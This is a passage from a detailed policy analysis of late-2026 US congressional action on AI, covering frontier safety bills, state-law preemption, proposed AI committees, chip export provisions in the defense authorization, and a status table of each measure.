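The election result probably explains much of that shift. While Republicans controlled both chambers, a Democrat who wanted federal safety rules needed Republican leaders to schedule a markup and a vote, and many of those Republicans wanted preemption in return. Democrats disagreed about whether to accept that trade. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that favored cooperation and compromise and another that wanted sweeping regulation. By November the first group had less reason to compromise, because Democrats would control the schedule from 3 January.

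Inaction would now also leave developers subject to more state rules. Without a federal law, SB 53 would stay in force, and the New York and Illinois duties would begin in January. This gave companies that wanted a single national standard a stronger reason to bargain, while supporters of state laws could wait. Safety advocates still stood to lose from delay, because only Congress could create a federal power to stop a dangerous model.

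The timing supports this explanation, because Trahan dropped preemption little more than two weeks after the election. But she had faced pressure at home since June, when Massachusetts groups asked her to reconsider, and the summer's break-ins had strengthened the case for strict rules. She might have partly changed her position even if Republicans had kept the House.

Preemption could return, because Democrats will still need Republicans in the Senate. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote after the election that his party could hold as many as 56 seats. With 56, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill, while Mark Warner would have needed a dozen or more in September. Democrats could realistically find four, especially if some Republicans share Maloy's view of state authority.

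The president is a harder obstacle. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, meaning all 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans. If Trump were willing to sign any safety law in 2027, he could ask in return for preemption, which he had long favored. The November proposals show the Democrats' opening position better than they show what could become law.

### Replies from Republicans, the White House and companies

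Apart from Maloy, Republicans had said little about the new House texts by early December. Republican leaders in both chambers appear not to have responded publicly, and the talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar had produced no bill that could serve as a reply.

The White House does not appear to have taken a position on either proposal, but it did tighten its own voluntary system. The Super Intelligence Force, the group of senior officials Trump had set up in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported. The September accord had set no deadline.

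The deadline makes it easier to see who has kept that promise, but the accord sets no standard for the audit, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor on 30 December. The deadline also helps the administration politically, because officials can say in January that outside auditing has begun without a new law. Democrats can reply that under Trahan's version, the government would choose the evaluators.

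None of the major frontier developers appears to have commented publicly on the two House proposals. Based on its earlier positions, OpenAI would probably welcome the testing and object to the floor.

Anthropic's October draft was further from Trahan's revision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the laboratories could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that followed a framework the company had promoted since June. The company had since promised a revision but had not said whether it would accept government-assigned evaluators or a federal floor.

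### Hickenlooper's proposal for a Senate select committee

Democrats also had to decide which committee would handle AI legislation. A standing committee is permanent and has a fixed subject, while a select committee is created for a particular task, often an investigation. AI legislation can fall under several standing committees. The broad package that Ted Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April went to seven House committees, and any of them could have delayed it.

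On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Hickenlooper revived the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader.

The letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". Hickenlooper wanted the next leader to support outside evaluation of AI systems, deal with cyber and biological risks, and set clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to examine how to promote competition and open-source development, and to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement to keep AI systems from advancing on their own beyond human control.

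Three days earlier, Hickenlooper had compared frontier models with nuclear weapons and airplanes as technologies that need regulation, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). He still wanted the United States to compete with China, but he doubted that AI needed "unlimited" self-improvement. Even he, a careful Democrat interested in innovation, was now considering something far stronger than the measurements OpenAI had requested.

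Hickenlooper's select committee would have the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology and would add to the work of existing committees. He did not specify whether it could write bills or only hold hearings and recommend bills. Letting it send bills to the floor would take power from the standing committees. Limiting it to recommendations would cause less resentment, but its proposals would have to go through the same committees he feared were too slow.

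He also hoped the committee would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. That goal may have appealed to the two candidates, but it conflicts with the need for Republican votes. The Senate creates a select committee by passing a resolution, which determined opponents can debate at length. Democrats might therefore need 60 votes to set up the committee, and Republicans would have little reason to help the other party promote itself.

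### Van Hollen's joint committee

Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, answered on 23 November with a three-part plan to bring bipartisan bills on AI safety, affordability and national security to the Senate floor, create a bipartisan joint committee, and have existing committees oversee the industry more closely. He wanted compulsory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for the risks their products create, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

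He also called for kill switches and other ways to shut systems down, and for a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control. That ban is narrower than one on all self-improvement, and probably easier to defend, because companies already use AI to write much of their code. Regulators would still have to judge in advance which kinds of improvement could lead to an escape.

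A joint committee, with members from both the House and the Senate, could help the two chambers develop one text instead of negotiating between different versions at the end. But both chambers would have to agree to create it, and existing joint committees, such as the Joint Economic Committee, mainly study issues and do not send bills to the floor. Van Hollen wanted his committee to draw on a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation, which the standing committees would presumably then have to approve.

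He also proposed to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that gave Congress technical advice until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. This may be the more useful part of the plan, because Congress has plenty of committees but few staff who can judge whether a company's safety test was any good. A revived office would give lawmakers advice that did not come from the companies or the executive branch. But hiring would take time, so the office could hardly help with a bill in January.

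### The House select committee

Representatives Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Lieu had been preparing for a House select committee since before the election. LaCasse, citing Politico, reported in September that the committee would have subpoena power and that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, was open to creating it. Foster said voters in his district often named AI as their top concern. Lieu was again calling for legislation requiring a kill switch.

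Their plan is easier to carry out than either Senate proposal. The House can create a select committee by majority vote, so Democrats would not need Republican support if they stayed united. Josh Hawley could only ask OpenAI for answers by letter, but a committee with subpoena power could demand internal messages and testimony, and go to court if the company refused.

Existing committees will have that power as well. Democrats had already promised several investigations, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of them. On 23 November Jeffries, by then the speaker-designate, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and of what he called a "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department.

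That accusation creates a problem for the Democrats' own legislation. All three frontier bills would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which Trump appointees will run until at least January 2029. If Democrats believe the department abuses its powers over chips, they have to explain why it should decide which AI models are too dangerous to release. Court review, fixed criteria or an independent agency would help, although creating an agency would take longer and probably meet more Republican resistance.

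### Objections to a new committee

Senators in both parties objected to the proposals, including Cruz and Ron Wyden, a long-serving Oregon Democrat. In the House, LaCasse expected Democrats whose committees already oversee AI to be hard to win over. Senior members spend years earning their places on standing committees, and a new committee would take attention from them and perhaps some of their authority.

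The objection can be right even though it is self-interested. A new committee needs members, staff and rules before it can start work, and Maria Cantwell already had a framework that the Commerce Committee could turn into a bill. John Kennedy had feared that Rand Paul's study committee would delay legislation, and a new committee could do the same if standing committees waited for its recommendations before acting.

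There is a stronger case for using a new committee to investigate and coordinate than to write the first safety law. A House select committee could question companies about the break-ins while the Energy and Commerce Committee worked on Trahan's bill or the SAFE AI Act. In the Senate, where creating a committee might also need 60 votes, Democrats would probably do better to look for four Republicans to support a bill.

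### The contest for Senate leader

Schumer appeared to prefer working through the existing committees. His spokesperson told Giella that he had spent months working on an AI agenda with incoming Democratic chairs and other senators so that they could "hit the ground running" in January with comprehensive legislation. Schumer could cite the AI forums he had organized with experts and company leaders, which led to a list of policy priorities in 2024, but his critics could point out that Congress did not turn that list into a frontier safety law.

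Van Hollen, who entered the race on 12 November, made the Senate's slowness part of his campaign, telling reporters that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. He was right about the pace, but a new leader could not change it alone because the rules that let a minority prolong debate would still apply.

On 23 November The 29th Vote, which tracked the contest, counted 16 senators for Schumer and six for Van Hollen, including Bernie Sanders. Three more opposed Schumer without naming a choice, and about 31 were undecided or had not made their views clear. The winner needs 29 votes in the caucus of 56, so Schumer was 13 short. Van Hollen would have needed 20 of the 31 even if all three uncommitted opponents of Schumer joined him.

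As of 6 December, no result of the contest appears to have been announced. Neither chamber appears to have created an AI committee, and Democrats could not set one up on their own before they take control on 3 January.

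## The defense bill, and where every measure stood in early December

While Democrats planned for January, the outgoing Congress still had two bills it could hardly avoid passing, the annual defense authorization and a measure to fund the government after 11 December. By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three bills on AI chip exports to the defense authorization. The chip bills would limit the computing power Chinese companies can buy or rent, but would not require OpenAI or any other frontier developer to test a model or report an incident.

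### Why the must-pass bills mattered

The parties were struggling to cooperate even on less disputed technology bills. On 18 November Democrats boycotted a markup in Cruz's Commerce Committee, which would also handle a Senate AI safety bill. Republicans approved several technology and cybersecurity bills without them, but the boycott left the future of the bipartisan ones uncertain, according to CyberScoop's *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026). A frontier safety bill was likely to face more trouble because it divided members within each party.

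The defense authorization is a better vehicle because most members of both parties want it to pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution also expects Trump to sign almost anything in it, because the president wants more money for defense and the Iran war (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). But Trump vetoed a defense authorization in December 2020, partly because Congress had not used it to repeal a legal protection for social media companies. Congress overrode that veto on 1 January 2021, two days before its term ended. The bill's main advantage is that it often has the two-thirds support needed to override a veto.

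The Senate Armed Services Committee says the authorization sets "funding levels and authorities" for the military. Separate spending bills, which were further behind, provide the money. By August, three of the four House and Senate committees that handle the defense budget had marked up their versions, according to McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) shows that the Senate's defense spending bill was still a committee draft on 15 November.

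If Congress could not finish the full-year spending bills by 11 December, it could pass another temporary extension, and leaders usually keep contested additions out of those. House rules also generally bar changes to permanent law in spending bills, unless the House waives the rule. Spending bills were therefore a poor route for new duties and penalties. They could more easily have given CAISI money to hire the testers that OpenAI's plan for compulsory federal evaluations would need.

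### How a provision gets into the final text

The House and Senate write separate defense bills, and the leaders of the two Armed Services committees then negotiate a single version. For fiscal 2027, those leaders were Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed and Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to them.

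The rules for a formal conference committee limit negotiators to matters that at least one chamber sent them, though the chambers can waive the limit. In recent years, leaders have often negotiated informally instead, which lets them add provisions that neither chamber has passed. A frontier safety rule could have entered the defense bill this way even though no committee had approved one.

By custom, though, a nonmilitary provision needs the consent of the committees that normally handle its subject. Suppose a senator wanted to add only the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The four negotiators would ask the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee whether they agreed. Cruz might want the provision to override state reporting laws, and Cantwell might refuse. Using the defense bill would let the senator skip a markup and a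 separate floor vote, but it would not settle the dispute that had stalled the Senate talks.

Once the negotiators release their text, both chambers normally vote on the whole of it without amendments, so anyone who wants to add a provision has to persuade the negotiators before then.

### What the two defense bills contained

The House acted first. Its Armed Services Committee approved a bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the full House passed it on 22 July as H.R. 8800. The bill authorizes about $1.15 trillion. Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a provision to stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese-made silicon carbide semiconductors. House Republicans also added the SAVE America Act, an elections bill, which gave Senate Democrats a reason unrelated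 to AI to oppose the House version.

The Senate was slower. On 14 July Democrats voted against opening debate on its bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. The next day, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by a bill's leaders, would include the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The House defense bill appears to have had no counterpart to these, although the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three. The full Senate had apparently not passed its defense bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version.

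The committee markups also covered autonomous weapons policy, the purchase of AI systems and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

| Provision | Who would mainly have to act | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Makers of advanced AI chips | Exports |
| Chip Security Act | Commerce Department and companies shipping AI chips abroad | Exports |
| MATCH Act | Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment | Exports |
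| Limits on Chinese silicon carbide semiconductors | Pentagon and its suppliers | Procurement |
| Provisions on buying AI systems | Pentagon | Procurement |
| Autonomous weapons policy | Pentagon | Military use |

None of these provisions imposes safety requirements on frontier developers. If Halden, the invented company from the earlier examples, finished a model that could help someone make a virus more dangerous, nothing in the table would require Halden to tell the government or delay the release.

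Procurement rules can still affect developers that sell to the military. LawAI notes that the previous year's defense act called for a standard framework to assess AI models the Pentagon already uses. A company that wants military contracts may change its product to meet such a standard, but companies that don't sell to the Pentagon can ignore it.

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for stronger safeguards in the 2027 bill, which would have bound the Defense Department as it developed AI-enabled military systems. These safeguards were not a substitute for the rules OpenAI had requested.

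### The chip package

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. It would also address Chinese companies' remote use of such chips through data centers in other countries, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the United States already allows some sales of the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, case by case.

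The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips shipped abroad or to monitor their inventories. The aim is to catch smuggling, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would give allied countries 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. This matters most to the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened the act so that these companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

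China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported in July (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the White House in September to remove or weaken them, according to Mills (*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Nvidia had also helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill in 2025. That act would have made exporters certify that American buyers had priority for advanced chips, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

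This time support was broader. Banks, an Indiana Republican, worked with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee. Three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, wrote to House leaders in August asking them to accept the Senate's measures (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Warren, Schumer and Andy Kim held a news conference on Trump's meeting with President Xi in September, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Democrats as pressing the president over his dealings with China.

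Huang resigned in November over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy and returned to his job 11 days later. Marketplace reported that the episode and his testimony to Congress had revived interest in the chip bills. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI saw as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, and expected lawmakers to bargain with Trump over them.

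His upper estimate looks cautious given what happened the same day. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Scott's was the last approval the leaders needed and that the final text could come out within days. That text does not appear to have been public by 6 December, so the wording could still change, and neither chamber had voted.

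The chip package had committee support that the frontier safety bills lacked. The House committee responsible for exports had approved versions of each chip bill, and both the chair and the senior Democrat on the Senate committee supported them. Cruz and Cantwell had not agreed on frontier safety. The chip bills also raised no dispute over state law, because export control is a federal matter.

If the package becomes law, Congress will have acted on one minor part of OpenAI's request, its call for tighter export controls on chips. But that would be weak evidence that the company influenced Congress, since by July senators had already been promoting the chip bills for months.

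### Frontier rules and preemption in the final talks

It is unconfirmed whether anyone asked the negotiators to add frontier safety rules or preemption of state AI laws to either year-end bill in 2026. Lawmakers and lobbyists can make such requests privately, and the final text would show only those that succeeded. The 2025 attempt to add preemption was public, but negotiators left preemption out of the compromise text of more than 3,000 pages, MeriTalk reported that December.

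Republicans had a last chance to try again while they controlled both chambers, but Democrats had even less reason to agree than in 2025. A frontier safety provision without preemption might have attracted Democrats, but Cruz had objected to Warner's bill and would probably have objected to this provision too.

### Every measure as of 6 December 2026

| Measure | Chamber | Introduced and numbered | Committee action | Floor action | Latest known status |
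|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | House | H.R. 8516, April | Sent to seven committees | None known | In committee since April |
| Great American AI Act | House | No, discussion draft | None | None | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act, 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | House | H.R. 9925, 23 July | Sent to two committees, no markup known | None known | Trahan outlined a revision, 19 November |
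| SAFE AI Act | House | No, discussion draft | None | None | Draft published, 2 December |
| Bill on suing AI developers | House | No, discussion draft | None | None | Draft released, 7 October |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | Senate | No | Cruz canceled a summer markup | None | Apparently unpublished, 6 December |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Senate | S. 2938, September 2025 | In Commerce, no markup known | None known | No further action by June |
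| Warner's July bill | Senate | S. 5061, 21 July | None known | None known | Introduced, 21 July |
| Warner's September bill | Senate | No number on 29 September | None known | Cruz objected, 29 September | Warner promised to keep pushing, 1 October |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Senate | Number unconfirmed | None known | Paul objected, 16 September | No later action known |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Both | Unconfirmed | None known | None known | Unveiled, 23 September |
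| Young's bill on voluntary standards | Senate | S. 3952 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Introduced in 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | Senate | No bill text | None | None | Released, 7 October |
| Schiff's MONITOR Act | Senate | Introduced, number unconfirmed | None known | None known | Introduced in the week of 30 November |
| New AI committees | Both | Proposals only | None known | None known | Apparently not created, 6 December |
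| Three chip export bills | Both | Introduced | House Foreign Affairs approved versions | No separate vote confirmed | Scott approved adding them to the defense bill, 3 December |
| Defense authorization | Both | H.R. 8800 | Both Armed Services committees wrote versions | House passed its version, 22 July | Final text expected within days, 4 December |
| Defense spending bill | Senate | No, committee draft | Awaiting markup | None | Draft dated 15 November |

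None of the bills that would place binding duties on frontier developers is known to have had a markup.

Congress can pass AI legislation when members agree to address a narrower harm. As of 3 August, Steptoe's selective tracker listed one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which Cruz sponsored in the Senate. The act covers sexually exploitative images published without consent, including deepfakes. The House also passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026.

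### The days and steps left

On Sunday, 6 December, the House had nine scheduled weekdays left, through 17 December. The Senate had ten, through its target adjournment date of 18 December. Either chamber could take a Friday off or leave early, and leaders could also keep members in Washington longer or call them back at any time before 3 January.

The defense bill could fit into that time. If the negotiators released their text on Monday, 7 December, House members could have the usual 72 hours to read it and still vote on Thursday. The Senate can consider a compromise between the chambers without first debating whether to take it up. Thune could therefore move to end debate on Thursday, hold the vote on that motion on Monday the 14th, and reach final passage on the 15th even if opponents used all 30 remaining hours of debate.

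A standalone frontier bill was much further from becoming law. The following schedule for the FRONTIER Act assumes that both House committees cooperate, House leaders shorten the usual waiting periods, and Thune brings the bill to the Senate floor without a committee markup.

| Earliest realistic date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 December | Energy and Commerce approves the bill, and the Science Committee gives up its turn |
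| 14 December | The House passes it |
| 15 December | Thune moves to take it up and asks to end debate on that motion |
| 17 December | Senators vote on ending debate, which takes 60 votes |
| 18 December | After up to 30 more hours, the Senate takes up the bill, and Thune asks to end debate on the bill itself |
| 22 December | Senators hold a second 60-vote test, if they have taken the weekend off |
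| 23 December | After up to 30 more hours, the Senate passes the House text unchanged |

Even this schedule runs five days past the Senate's target for adjournment. Any change in the Senate would add another House vote.

Trump would then have ten days to act, not counting Sundays. If the bill reached him on 23 December, his deadline would be 4 January, the day after the 119th Congress ends. In that case he could stop the bill by not signing it, and Congress could not override him.

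The House can suspend its rules and pass a bill in an afternoon with a two-thirds majority, and the Senate can do the same by unanimous consent. A frontier safety law was therefore still possible on 6 December, but a single senator's objection would send it back to the slower schedule.
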